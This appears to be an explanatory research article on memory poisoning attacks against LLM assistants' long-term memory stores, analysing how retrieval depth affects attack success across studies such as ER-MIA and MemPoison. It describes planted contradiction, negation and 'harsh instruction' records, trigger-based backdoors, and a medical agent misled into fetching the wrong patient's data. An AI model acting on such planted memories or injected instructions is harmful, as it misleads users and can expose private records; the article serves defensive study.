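# Why retrieving more memories can strengthen an attack on a language model's memory

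## How a memory system chooses what the model reads

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It works only from the text in its current input, the context window, which has a fixed size. Developers who want an assistant to remember its users therefore add a long-term memory, a program that saves short records of past conversations, searches them when a new query arrives, and adds the best matches to the model's input. In a memory poisoning attack, someone gets a false or manipulative record into this collection, and that record later changes an answer. The number of records the program fetches for each query, called the retrieval depth or k, affects both the quality of ordinary answers and the damage a planted record can do.

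The program could avoid the search by giving the model the whole history every time. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mem0*, the paper that introduced the memory system of that name. They used LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about ten long conversations, which average about 26,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). Given the full text, the model got about 73% of the answers right, as judged by another model, against 67% with Mem0. But the slowest 5% of answers took at least 17 seconds with the full text, against 1.4 seconds with Mem0. Because of this delay, and because a history that runs for months eventually outgrows any context window, the program has to select what the model reads.

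### From conversation to stored records

The memory store is the collection of text records that a system keeps from past interactions and searches later. In the 2025 version of Mem0, the store is a flat collection of short sentences. A language model reads each new pair of messages, along with a running summary and the previous ten messages, and lists the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the program looks up the ten most similar records in the store. The model then chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing record, delete a record that the fact contradicts, or do nothing.

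In *A-MEM*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave their records more structure. Each note holds the original text and its time, plus keywords, tags and a description that a language model writes. The system links each new note to related older ones and may rewrite the older notes' keywords, tags and descriptions to fit. When the model answers a question, Mem0 gives it plain sentences, while A-Mem gives it text with keywords and context attached, according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026).

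Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a memory store that, since April 2026, adds new records without updating or deleting old ones. When a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both the old fact and the new one. It also now records the assistant's own statements, such as a confirmed booking. Under the older design, a planted record could lead the model to delete or overwrite a true one. Now the true record survives, but so does the false one, even after a later correction, and the two compete for places in the list of retrieved memories.

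### Ranking the records

The program searches the store by measuring how close records are to the query. It uses an encoder, a small neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. The encoder embeds each record when it enters the store and each query when it arrives. In A-Mem, a record's embedding covers its keywords, tags and description as well as the original text.

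Write $e_q$ for the query's embedding and $e_i$ for that of record $m_i$. Their cosine similarity is

$$s(q, m_i) = \frac{e_q \cdot e_i}{|e_q|\,|e_i|}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program sorts all the records in the store $M$ by this score and keeps the first k:

$$R_k(q) = \{\, m_i \in M : \mathrm{rank}(s(q, m_i)) \le k \,\}$$

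Suppose a user asks "What can I cook for Dana on Saturday?" and the store holds six records. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for this example. The query's embedding is (1, 0).

| Record | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Dana is coming to dinner on Saturday | (24, 7) | 0.96 |
| The user cooked beef lasagne for Dana in March | (12, 5) | 0.92 |
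| Dana has been a vegetarian since June | (15, 8) | 0.88 |
| Dana is allergic to peanuts | (4, 3) | 0.80 |
| The user's oven has a broken timer | (3, 4) | 0.60 |
| The user's car insurance renews in May | (7, 24) | 0.28 |

With k = 2, the program fetches the records about the dinner date and the lasagne. The reader, the language model that writes the answer from the retrieved records, might well suggest beef lasagne again. With k = 4, it also receives the records that Dana is a vegetarian and allergic to peanuts, so it can give a sensible answer.

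The last step is to combine the retrieved memories and the question into a text prompt. Mem0's 2025 prompt lists the memories with their timestamps above the question, with instructions to answer in a few words and to use the most recent memory when two contradict each other. No step checks whether a record is true. As Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ER-MIA*, a planted record can influence the output without being verified, so it only has to rank high enough to be retrieved.

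Ranking memories by cosine similarity alone is a simplification of how Mem0 now works. According to its migration guide, Mem0 combines embedding similarity, keyword matches and matching names into one score. The experiments by Piehl and colleagues predate that change.

### Who can write to the store

Retrieval of this kind was first used on document collections rather than conversations. In retrieval-augmented generation, an operator assembles a collection of texts, and the program searches it in the way just described. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) studied attacks on three such collections, two drawn from Wikipedia and one from web documents, each with millions of texts. To poison one, an attacker has to place text where the operator will collect it.

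Conversations with the assistant fill a memory store directly, without such an operator. Piehl and colleagues stress that both Mem0 and A-Mem can save content from an ordinary chat without a command if it looks plausible and important. In their experiments, the planted records entered the store after the true ones and through the same channel.

That gives anyone who can chat with an assistant a way to write to its store, though not automatically to somebody else's. Mem0 requires every search to name a user, an agent, an application or a session, according to *Search memories* in its technical documentation. If a search covers only the victim's own records, it never returns an outsider's chats, so the outsider needs material that the victim brings in. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this route with documents that a user shares with the assistant. The manipulated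 documents caused a false record about the user in up to 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 records that aimed to change an agent's actions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) placed the material in the result of a tool call, such as an email that the assistant reads during a task. All five memory systems tested, including A-Mem and Mem0, were susceptible, but to very different degrees.

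A poisoned memory is a record that an attacker got into the store to change later answers, and a clean memory is one that no attacker planted or altered. The poison budget is the number of poisoned memories the attacker gets into the store, either in total or for each targeted question.

### Why designers raise k

In the toy store, the vegetarian record ranked third because the lasagne record resembled the query more. This problem gets worse in large stores. Mem0 reports that when a history reaches ten million tokens, similar content recurs often, and the search cannot always rank the right record above similar ones. Its score on questions that draw on several sessions fell from 65.2 at one million tokens to 26.1 at ten million. A longer list is more likely to include the right record when it is ranked too low.

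Some questions also need more than one record, like the one about Dana. Researchers call these multi-hop questions, and *AMA* (2026) counts 282 among the 1,540 LoCoMo questions it uses. At k = 1, the reader receives at most one of the records it needs.

Raising k can improve answers a lot when k starts low. Chhikara and colleagues ran a comparison system that cut each conversation into chunks of 256 tokens. The judge accepted 50% of the answers when the system retrieved one chunk and 61% when it retrieved two. But Xu and colleagues raised k from 10 to 50 in A-Mem and found that answers generally improved at first, then levelled off or got slightly worse. They suggest that the extra records add noise and make the input harder to process.

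Records are short, so a high k adds relatively few tokens to the prompt. Mem0's introductory code example fetches three records, and its search defaults to ten. The company used 200 for its published benchmark results, which comes to about 7,000 tokens per query, or about 35 per record. The documented maximum is 1,000 records.

### What the experiments measure

Most studies of conversational memory score answers with F1, a measure of word overlap between the answer and a reference. Precision P is the fraction of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and recall R is the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the answer. *MGRetrieval* (2026) gives the usual formula:

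$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The official LoCoMo procedure, which *MemRouter* (2026) sets out, first removes punctuation, articles and capital letters and reduces words to their stems.

F1 is a rough guide to whether an answer is correct. Chhikara and colleagues give the example of the reference "Alice was born in March" and the answer "Alice is born in July". Three of the five words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.6. The answer "March" is correct but scores 0.33, because it covers one of the five reference words. Piehl and colleagues therefore emphasize how far F1 falls from its level without an attack. Even a large fall could mean that the reader gave the attacker's answer, another wrong answer, or no answer.

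Two further measures describe the retrieved list before the reader uses it. The hit rate is the share of queries for which at least one of the k retrieved memories is poisoned. The poisoned share is the fraction of those k memories that are poisoned. A list of ten with one poisoned memory counts as a hit but has a poisoned share of 10%, so the hit rate can be near 100% even when the lists are mostly clean. *PoisonedRAG* calls the poisoned share "precision", and its "F1-Score" measures which texts the search found, not the overlap between answers.

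Attack success rate usually means the share of attacked queries whose answer is the one the attacker wanted. *PoisonedRAG* counts a success when the attacker's chosen answer appears anywhere in the output. Piehl and colleagues use the term more loosely, counting a success when a question's score drops at all after the poisoning or, in a stricter version, when it drops from above zero to zero. Percentages from the two studies are not comparable, because only Piehl and colleagues would count a success when a reader replies "I don't know" to a question it used to get right.

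### Dilution or exposure

Suppose an attacker adds a poisoned memory to the six records about Dana's dinner, a false statement that she has gone back to eating meat. The poisoned memory's effect at each k depends on where it ranks.

Say the poisoned memory's similarity is 0.98, which puts it first. At k = 2, the reader receives it alongside the dinner date, with nothing to contradict it, and the poisoned share is one half. At k = 4, the share falls to one quarter, and the list now includes the record that Dana is vegetarian. This weakening of a poisoned memory's effect by clean memories retrieved beside it is called dilution, and it is the reason to expect a larger k to be safer. If an attacker can plant at most N poisoned memories for a question, the poisoned share cannot exceed N/k, so when k is larger than N, the list must include some clean memories. *PoisonedRAG* by default planted five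 texts per question and retrieved five, so the whole list could be poisoned. But the attack would weaken in proportion to the poisoned share only if the reader gave each record roughly equal weight.

If the false record's similarity is instead 0.85, it is absent at k = 2 and the attack fails. At k = 4 it takes fourth place, next to the true record about Dana's diet, and pushes the peanut allergy out of the list. If the store and the ranking stay the same, raising k keeps every record already in the list, so it can add poisoned memories but never remove one. A larger k also makes it more likely that particular records are fetched together for the same query (co-retrieval), which helps any attack that relies on several planted records at once.

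Piehl and colleagues tested Mem0 at k = 10, 20 and 30 and concluded that retrieving more records "amplifies adversarial interference rather than mitigating it". Yet both effects can occur in the same store, since a poisoned memory that ranks first for one query may rank fifteenth for another.

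## The experiment at k = 10, 20 and 30

*ER-MIA* contains the most direct test of whether retrieving more memories protects a system like Mem0. Piehl and colleagues asked the same questions at three retrieval depths (k = 10, 20 and 30), with clean and poisoned memory stores. In all four attacks they tried, the answers were worse at k = 30 than at k = 10. The differences are small, and the paper's explanation accounts for only part of them.

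### The set-up

For each of the ten LoCoMo conversations, Piehl and colleagues let Mem0 build its store, added the poisoned memories, and then asked the questions. The reader was Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and the encoder was nomic-embed-text. They left out LoCoMo's "adversarial" questions, which the conversation does not answer.

The attacker cannot see the model's parameters, the stored records or the retrieved lists, and can only chat in ways that cause new records to be saved. Piehl and colleagues assume the attacker has some general knowledge, such as that memory systems compare embeddings and which encoders are widely used.

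To make a poisoned memory rank high, the attacker writes it to resemble a clean memory or an expected question. In the formal definition, every poisoned memory $m'$ must have some clean memory $m$ in the store for which

$$\cos(\phi(m), \phi(m')) \ge \sigma_s$$

Here $\phi(m)$ is the embedding of $m$, and $\sigma_s$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A record can meet this condition and still contradict the clean memory, because texts that use similar words about the same subject tend to have nearby embeddings.

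The test at different depths covers four kinds of poisoned memory. A contradiction states the opposite of a clean memory. A general negation states that there is no information about a subject, and a harsh instruction tells the reader to always deny knowing about that subject. A targeted-question record repeats a question the attacker expects and gives a false answer.

The attacks use many poisoned memories. For the first three kinds, Piehl and colleagues wrote one poisoned memory for every clean one, so about half the store would be poisoned if Mem0 kept them all. To do this, the attacker must have seen the earlier conversations, though they cannot look into the store. The targeted-question attack used one poisoned memory per question. It doesn't require past conversations, but the attacker has to know the questions in advance.

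### The scores

The table gives F1 in percent for all questions and for the multi-hop ones, along with the hit rate.

| Poisoned memories | k | Overall F1 | Multi-hop F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 23.60 | 19.51 | 0% |
| None | 20 | 26.14 | 21.70 | 0% |
| None | 30 | 25.57 | 23.24 | 0% |
| Contradiction | 10 | 11.31 | 16.20 | 99.80% |
| Contradiction | 20 | 11.15 | 15.18 | 99.95% |
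| Contradiction | 30 | 10.40 | 13.27 | 100% |
| Targeted question | 10 | 11.99 | 10.95 | 98.59% |
| Targeted question | 20 | 11.14 | 13.82 | 99.80% |
| Targeted question | 30 | 10.20 | 12.86 | 99.95% |
| General negation | 10 | 5.79 | 7.09 | 99.55% |
| General negation | 20 | 5.55 | 5.90 | 99.95% |
| General negation | 30 | 5.20 | 6.51 | 100% |
| Harsh instruction | 10 | 6.56 | 7.91 | 98.19% |
| Harsh instruction | 20 | 5.85 | 7.81 | 100% |
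| Harsh instruction | 30 | 6.16 | 7.68 | 100% |

One of the multi-hop scores appears to be a copying error. The 16.20 for contradiction at k = 10 is A-Mem's score in the paper's main results, where Mem0's is 13.81. The overall score confirms this. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, used the same 1,540 questions, which consist of 841 single-hop, 282 multi-hop, 321 temporal and 96 open-domain ones. Weighting Mem0's four scores by these numbers gives

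$$\frac{841 \times 12.13 + 282 \times 13.81 + 321 \times 8.38 + 96 \times 6.64}{1540} = 11.31$$

which is the overall score in the table. With 16.20 in place of 13.81, it would be 11.75. The correction changes the pattern, too. As printed, the multi-hop scores fall steadily as k grows, but with 13.81 they rise at k = 20 and then drop to slightly below where they started.

Without an attack, the overall score rose by 2.5 points between k = 10 and k = 20, then fell by 0.6 between k = 20 and k = 30. Scores on multi-hop questions kept rising, so the decline came from the other 1,258 questions, whose average score fell from about 27.1 to 26.1.

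Under attack, the overall scores fell by between 0.4 and 1.8 points from k = 10 to k = 30. The only increase between consecutive values of k was for harsh instructions, from k = 20 to k = 30. The targeted-question attack had the largest overall fall, although multi-hop answers improved by 1.9 points while the average for the other question types dropped from about 12.2 to 9.6. Multi-hop questions have more to gain from a longer list of memories, which may be why they improved even when some of those memories were poisoned.

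### Separating the attack from the better clean score

Piehl and colleagues argue that a larger k improves clean performance and makes the system more vulnerable at the same time. One way to measure vulnerability is the share of the clean score that the attack destroys. If $C_k$ is the clean score at depth k and $A_k$ is the score under attack, the relative loss is

$$L_k = 1 - \frac{A_k}{C_k}$$

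This loss can grow because the attacked score falls or because the clean score rises. To separate the two, the last column below shows what the loss at k = 30 would be if the clean score had stayed at 23.60, its value at k = 10.

| Attack | Loss at k = 10 | Loss at k = 20 | Loss at k = 30 | Loss at k = 30, clean score fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 52.1% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 55.9% |
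| Targeted question | 49.2% | 57.4% | 60.1% | 56.8% |
| General negation | 75.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% | 78.0% |
| Harsh instruction | 72.2% | 77.6% | 75.9% | 73.9% |

For contradictions, the relative loss grew by about seven percentage points, and the higher clean score accounted for a little under half of that growth. That share was about 30% for targeted questions, 40% for general negations and 54% for harsh instructions. The relative loss can therefore be misleading. From k = 10 to k = 20, the score under contradiction barely moved, from 11.31 to 11.15, but the loss grew by five percentage points because the clean score had improved.

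The missed improvement is still a loss. A developer who raised k from 10 to 20 would expect better answers but would not get them with these poisoned memories in the store. If the extra records had diluted the poison, the attacked scores should have gone up, and overall they did not. But this is a weaker result than if the longer list had made the attacked system much worse.

Other memory systems may not show the same rise in clean scores. On LoCoMo, *MemFit* (2026) found no gain from retrieving 20 or 30 records instead of 10. *GAM* (2026) used a reader with seven billion parameters, and its score peaked at k = 10, then stayed flat or fell up to k = 40. In systems like these, the relative loss would grow only if the attacked score fell.

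### Nearly every list already contained poison

Piehl and colleagues attribute their result to poisoned and clean memories being retrieved together, which a larger k makes more likely. But at k = 10 the hit rate was already between 98.2% and 99.8%, so a larger k could newly poison only the few lists that had no poisoned memories.

As a rough estimate, suppose that a question loses the average amount, $C_{30} - A_{30}$, when its list first includes a poisoned memory. First exposure would then lower the overall score by this amount multiplied by the rise in the hit rate.

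| Attack | Rise in hit rate, k = 10 to 30 | Fall from first exposure | Actual fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.20 points | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Targeted question | 1.36 points | 0.21 | 1.79 |
| General negation | 0.45 points | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Harsh instruction | 1.81 points | 0.35 | 0.40 |

First exposure could account for most of the fall under harsh instructions, which was the smallest of the four falls. It accounts for 15% or less of the fall under each of the other attacks.

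The hit rates seem to cover more questions than the 1,540 used for the F1 scores. A rate of 99.95% corresponds to 1,985 of 1,986 questions, and no whole number out of 1,540 gives that figure. The full LoCoMo file has 1,986 questions, according to *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), so Piehl and colleagues probably included the adversarial questions when they counted hits. This makes little difference to the estimates, which would rise by less than a third even if every question without a poisoned memory at k = 10 were among the 1,540 scored ones.

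A more likely cause is that lists which already had some poisoned memories got more of them. In the three attacks that copy clean memories, each true record has a poisoned twin with a similar embedding, so the two should rank close together. A list of ten might then hold five such pairs and a list of thirty might hold fifteen, so the poisoned share would stay at about half. When a longer list reaches the record that answers the question, it probably brings in that record's twin as well. This alone could stop the attacked score from rising with the clean one.

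The targeted-question attack had the largest fall, which is harder to explain. Only one poisoned memory was written for each question, so that memory's share of the list should shrink from a tenth to a thirtieth. But each conversation has about 150 scored questions about the same two people, and poisoned memories written for some questions could easily be retrieved for others, so the total poisoned share might have stayed the same or even grown.

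Piehl and colleagues do not report how many poisoned memories each list held or where those memories ranked, so we can't check this. Some of the decline may also have been unrelated to the poison. Clean scores on questions other than multi-hop ones fell by about a point between k = 20 and k = 30, which suggests that this small reader had some trouble with the longer list itself.

### How much could be chance

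Piehl and colleagues give one score for each setting, without error bars. Chanhnourack's *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. He compared F1 on the same 1,540 LoCoMo questions under two ways of supplying the evidence to the reader, and estimated the error by repeatedly resampling whole conversations. When he scored only the final answer, the 95% intervals extended about 1.1 to 1.2 points on either side. Only the 1.79-point fall under the targeted-question attack would exceed that margin. But the intervals were about half as wide when he scored full responses, and they might also be narrower for scores as low as 5 or 6, which have less room to vary.

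Results can also change when researchers repeat a run with identical settings. In *HyMem* (2026), three such runs on LoCoMo scored between 87.9% and 89.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. A model judged those answers, so F1 scores may vary by a different amount. Still, 0.85 points is about the size of the drops under contradiction and general negation.

All four attacks moved in the same direction, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation. But they used the same conversations and questions, so a quirk of the data could affect them all. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) also estimates that 6.4% of LoCoMo's reference answers are wrong. These errors are the same at every k, so they should affect the scores themselves more than the differences between them.

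The test at different values of k also used only Mem0 and Llama 3.2 3B, so it doesn't show whether larger readers or A-Mem would also do worse with a longer list. At k = 10, larger readers were no safer. Contradictions reduced Mem0's F1, averaged equally over the four question types, by 50.1% with Llama, 50.2% with Gemma 3 27B and 50.8% with GPT-oss 20B.

### Why Mem0 lost more than A-Mem

At k = 10, attacks that imitated clean memories did far more damage to Mem0 than to A-Mem. General negations, for example, cut Mem0's average F1 by 72.9% with the Llama reader and A-Mem's by 13.9%. Piehl and colleagues suggest three reasons. Mem0's store is flat, so poisoned memories can compete with clean ones more easily. Mem0's update step may change or delete true records. And A-Mem's structured notes and links may dilute the influence of any single poisoned memory.

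The version of Mem0 that Chhikara and colleagues described can delete records. A larger k cannot bring back a deleted record, which might help explain why the attacked scores did not recover.

Such changes are rare in ordinary use, though. Bao and colleagues examined 33,902 decisions that Mem0 made while storing the LoCoMo conversations and found that only 1.90% changed or removed stored text. Poisoned memories that contradict true ones would probably trigger more of these changes. But deletion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scrambled copies of true records, which do not contradict anything, still lowered Mem0's score by 38% and A-Mem's by only 6%.

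Some evidence suggests that a flat store handles competing facts badly. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) tested memory systems without an attacker, partly on episodes in which similar facts competed. A-Mem scored 82.1% on these and Mem0 scored 41.1%. But Mem0 also trailed A-Mem by about 40 points or more on the other three kinds of test, so the gap may have little to do with competition between facts.

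The results for targeted questions fit the explanation less well. One poisoned memory per question reduced A-Mem's average F1 by 40.2% and Mem0's by 44.1% with the Llama reader. With two per question and Gemma 3 27B, A-Mem's F1 fell more than Mem0's, by 61.6% compared with 53.6%. Whatever protected A-Mem from altered copies of its records gave little protection from records that imitated the question. The two systems also used different encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for A-Mem and nomic-embed-text for Mem0, so differences in ranking could have contributed. Piehl and colleagues do not give A-Mem's hit rates.

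Mem0 resisted another kind of attack better than A-Mem did. Yang and colleagues put an instruction into the result of a tool call and measured how often an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna carried it out in later tasks. The agent did so in 7.90% of later tasks with Mem0 and 21.02% with A-Mem, partly because Mem0 extracts facts instead of saving the whole session. Some form of the instruction reached Mem0's store in 61% of runs, compared with 99% for A-Mem. In Piehl and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the hit rates show that a lot of poison got into Mem0's store.

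### Later tests

Piehl and colleagues posted *ER-MIA* as a preprint on February 17, 2026. As of early December 2026, there is no known revision or independent replication of the experiment.

Two later studies varied k with other attacks and found the same general trend. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, reports that harm grew with k while accuracy on clean cases stayed about the same for every k from 1 upwards. An improving baseline therefore cannot explain the increase in harm, although it explained part of the increase for Mem0.

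*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) tested values of k from 1 to 9 in a store of 1,000 records. The attack's effectiveness rose from 34–39% at k = 1 to 67–73% at k = 5, then increased little. The search also found poisoned memories more often as k rose. The effect was much larger than in Mem0, and it occurred at values of k small enough that the search could still miss the poisoned memories altogether.

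## How a longer list lets in poisoned memories that a short one leaves out

In the Mem0 experiment, at least 98% of the lists already contained a poisoned memory at k = 10, so Piehl and colleagues saw few cases where a longer list included poison that a shorter one left out. Other experiments used shorter lists, or poison that ranked lower, and in these a larger k helped the attacks far more.

### Why the hit rate never falls

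As the example of Dana's dinner showed, a larger k adds records to the list but never removes any. Write $r(q)$ for the rank of the best-ranked poisoned memory for query q. The list contains poison exactly when this rank is k or better, so the hit rate over the attacked queries is

$$H(k) = \Pr[\,r(q) \le k\,]$$

Raising k by one adds the queries whose best-ranked poisoned memory stands at exactly k + 1:

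$$H(k+1) - H(k) = \Pr[\,r(q) = k+1\,] \ge 0$$

The hit rate therefore cannot fall as k grows. If it rises from 20% at k = 3 to 60% at k = 5, the highest-ranked poisoned memory was fourth or fifth for 40% of the queries.

All this assumes the store stays the same. If an agent saves new records between tests, or an experimenter rebuilds the store for each k, a longer list can have a lower measured hit rate.

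A poisoned memory in the list does no harm if the reader ignores it. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, a paper on detecting poisoned memories, treats attack success as the hit rate multiplied by the chance that the reader acts on the poison once it is in the list. Writing $U(k)$ for that chance at depth k gives

$$A(k) = H(k)\,U(k)$$

Dilution can make $U(k)$ fall as $k$ grows, but attack success still rises if the hit rate grows by a larger factor than $U(k)$ shrinks.

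### Poison at random ranks and poison written to rank high

Suppose that each place in the ranking has a 5% chance of holding a poisoned memory, independently of the others. A list of k records misses the poison with probability $0.95^k$, so

$$H(k) = 1 - 0.95^k$$

This gives a hit rate of 14% at k = 3, 40% at k = 10 and 79% at k = 30, so over five times as many queries retrieve at least one poisoned memory at k = 30 as at k = 3. The average poisoned share is 5% at every k, so a longer list does not dilute this kind of poison.

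Attackers usually do much better than chance because they write their records to resemble the questions they expect. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this advantage in the SciFact and NFCorpus document collections. For each question, the researchers planted documents that repeated it and checked whether any reached the top ten. They did not test how a model would use those documents.

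With a search that combined keyword matching and a simple form of embedding, a single planted document reached the top ten for 100% of the SciFact questions and 88.9% of the NFCorpus ones. A randomly ranked document would have done so less than 0.3% of the time. Planting five documents per question raised the NFCorpus figure only to 91.0%, and those five made up just 0.14% of the collection. The poisoned fraction of a store is therefore a poor guide to the hit rate when the poison targets particular questions. A larger k cannot raise a hit rate that is already 100% at k = 10.

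Saturation takes a longer list when the attacker knows less about the question. Sung and colleagues also planted documents that contained only a few randomly chosen words from the target question. On 162 of the longer SciFact questions, five planted documents reached the top ten 39.5% of the time when each contained two of these words, and 89.5% of the time when each contained four. With two words, a longer list could still have let in planted documents for many more questions.

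Poisoned documents can also be retrieved for questions they do not target. When Sung and colleagues planted five documents for every question in the same collection, the average number of planted documents in the top ten rose from 5.0 to 6.3 on SciFact and from 4.2 to 6.2 on NFCorpus. Similar spillover may have kept the poisoned share up in Piehl and colleagues' targeted-question attack.

At the other extreme, some poisoned memories rank first. These attacks often rely on a trigger, a particular phrase or other feature in the agent's input that causes the poisoned memory to be retrieved. *MemVenom* (2026) tested this on web agents whose memories include images. At every k tested, the hit rate was high with the trigger and low without it. *MemPoison: Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents* planted a single record in Mem0 beside 2,000 clean ones, and it ranked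 first for 94% to 98% of the queries that contained the trigger, so reducing k to 1 would give almost no protection.

The same paper compared its attack with weaker ones, using five poisoned memories for each. All the hit rates approached 100% as k grew. For MINJA, one of the weaker attacks, a larger k also severely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. MINJA's poisoned memories had embeddings close to those of clean ones, so they were retrieved for unrelated queries.

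The memory system also affects how early an attack saturates. AgentPoison, an older attack that uses a trigger, had a hit rate of 100% at k = 5 when Gowda stored its records word for word. In Mem0, where a language model rewrites material before storing it, the hit rate dropped to zero. *MemPoison* likewise found that AgentPoison's record ranked first in Mem0 for at most 3% of triggered queries. The rewriting can remove the wording that made a poisoned record rank high.

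### A larger store pushes poison down the list

Clean memories compete with poisoned ones for places in the list. Suppose that a fraction p of the clean memories is more similar to the query than the best-ranked poisoned memory. In a store of N clean memories, the expected rank of that poisoned memory is

$$E[r] = 1 + pN$$

If p is 0.4%, the poisoned memory ranks about fifth among 1,000 clean memories and about thirteenth among 3,000. A list of five might include it when the store is smaller but would probably leave it out when the store is larger. If the designer raises k to 15 as the store grows, perhaps because true records are also getting harder to find, the list includes the poisoned memory again.

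Gowda tested three attacks at k = 5 in memory stores of different sizes. The attacks were AgentPoison, used with its trigger; MINJA, which plants its records through ordinary queries to the agent; and InjecMEM, which needs only one interaction. The table lists their hit rates.

| Clean memories in the store | AgentPoison (5 poisoned) | MINJA (10 poisoned) | InjecMEM (15 poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
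| 50 | 100% | 70% | 65% |
| 200 | 100% | 65% | 50% |
| 500 | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 14% | 7% |

If 15 poisoned memories were ranked at random among 1,000 clean ones, at least one would be in the top five about 7% of the time. InjecMEM therefore did no better than chance in the largest store. AgentPoison was unaffected because its records still ranked above all the added clean ones.

Store size alone doesn't easily explain MINJA's sudden drop between 500 and 1,000 memories. The figures for 1,000 match the paper's main experiment, which used 100 queries and five random seeds. The other figures are all multiples of five percentage points, which suggests a smaller test, so a different set-up may partly explain the drop. The store's contents also matter. MINJA's hit rate was 58% when Gowda used 1,000 records that included passages from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset.

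### A health-record agent at k = 3, 5 and 10

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) varied k, the number of closest-matching memories an agent uses as examples for each new question. The agent answers clinicians' questions by writing code to search patient records. All staff share its memory store, which holds past questions and the code that answered them. In the attack, poisoned memories lead the agent to look up a different patient from the one named in the question.

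The agent ranks records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The store started with six clean records, two of them about the targeted patient, and the attacker added four more records. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent returned the wrong patient's data, along with the hit rate for GPT-4o-mini.

| | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
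|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, attack success | 6% | 20% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini, hit rate | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attack success | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Dividing GPT-4o-mini's attack success by its hit rate gives an estimate of $U(k)$, the chance that the reader acts on poison when its list contains some. The estimate was 23% at k = 3, 40% at k = 5 and 38% at k = 10. Attack success nearly doubled between k = 5 and k = 10 because twice as many lists contained poison, while the reader became no more likely to act on it.

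The clean records in the list probably weakened the attack. When the store contained only poisoned memories, the hit rate was also 100%, and the attack succeeded in 62% of runs. At k = 10, where the list also contained clean records, it succeeded in 38%. It still succeeded much more often than at k = 3, where most lists contained no poisoned memories.

The result at k = 10 is largely due to the small size of the store. It held only ten records, six of them clean, so any list of seven or more had to include a poisoned one, and a list of ten returned the whole store. The shorter lists are more informative. If the records had been ranked at random, a list of five would have contained poison 98% of the time, but the actual figure was 50%. The poisoned memories ranked lower than they would have by chance, so a small k kept many of them out. Sunil and colleagues suggest this is because the clinician's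 question doesn't mention the second patient, which makes it closer in edit distance to clean records that mention only the first.

The figures for k = 3 also match those from an earlier run in which the attacker added two records instead of four. Some of the rise from k = 3 to k = 5 could therefore come from the extra records, although Sunil and colleagues report that the number of attack records made little difference.

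The Llama results are harder to interpret because that store also accumulated other queries. Sunil and colleagues report an "injection success rate" for Llama of 99% at k = 3, 94% at k = 5 and 98% at k = 10. For Llama, they describe this as the rate at which the memory accepted planted records, so it does not show how often those records reached the list. In a fixed store, that frequency could not fall as k increased.

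The test used one pair of patients and one question, with different wordings of the attack, so the percentages may not carry over to other cases. Sunil and colleagues, who also tested a filter that scores how much the agent should trust each record, expect the attack to be much harder in a hospital system with millions of records. Gowda's results support this for attacks that do not rank very high. Sunil and colleagues also think designers are unlikely to raise k much, because longer lists take more time and space, but ten, the largest k they tried, is already Mem0's default.

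### An agent with 1,000 memories

A larger store gives a better test because a list of five or ten retrieved memories is a small part of it. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues gave each agent 1,000 clean memories, including ones with the correct answers to the test questions. The attacker had no access to the agent or its store. The agent read the planted material in a tool call's result, saved some version of it, and might retrieve it in a later session.

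Zang and colleagues measured each stage separately. An attack passed the storage stage if the saved memory preserved the attacker's aim. It passed the retrieval stage if the list included any memory derived from the planted material, even one that had lost the aim. Retrieval rates can therefore be higher than storage rates. The attack succeeded overall if the agent's answer or actions then served the attacker's aim. Without any poison, agents served that aim in 0.35% of cases.

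They varied k in four settings. In the first, the attacker prepared the material on a copy of the same kind of system. In the others, the memory system, the models or both differed from those the attacker used. The table gives the results at k = 5. LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents, and ReMe is another memory system.

| Memory system and framework | Reader | Encoder | Stored | Retrieved | Succeeded |
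|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, LangGraph | GPT-5.4 | text-embedding-3-small | 76% | 99% | 73% |
| ReMe, CrewAI | GPT-5.4 | text-embedding-3-small | 68% | 94% | 67% |
| Mem0, LangGraph | GPT-5 | text-embedding-3-large | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| ReMe, CrewAI | GPT-5 | text-embedding-3-large | 72% | 96% | 69% |

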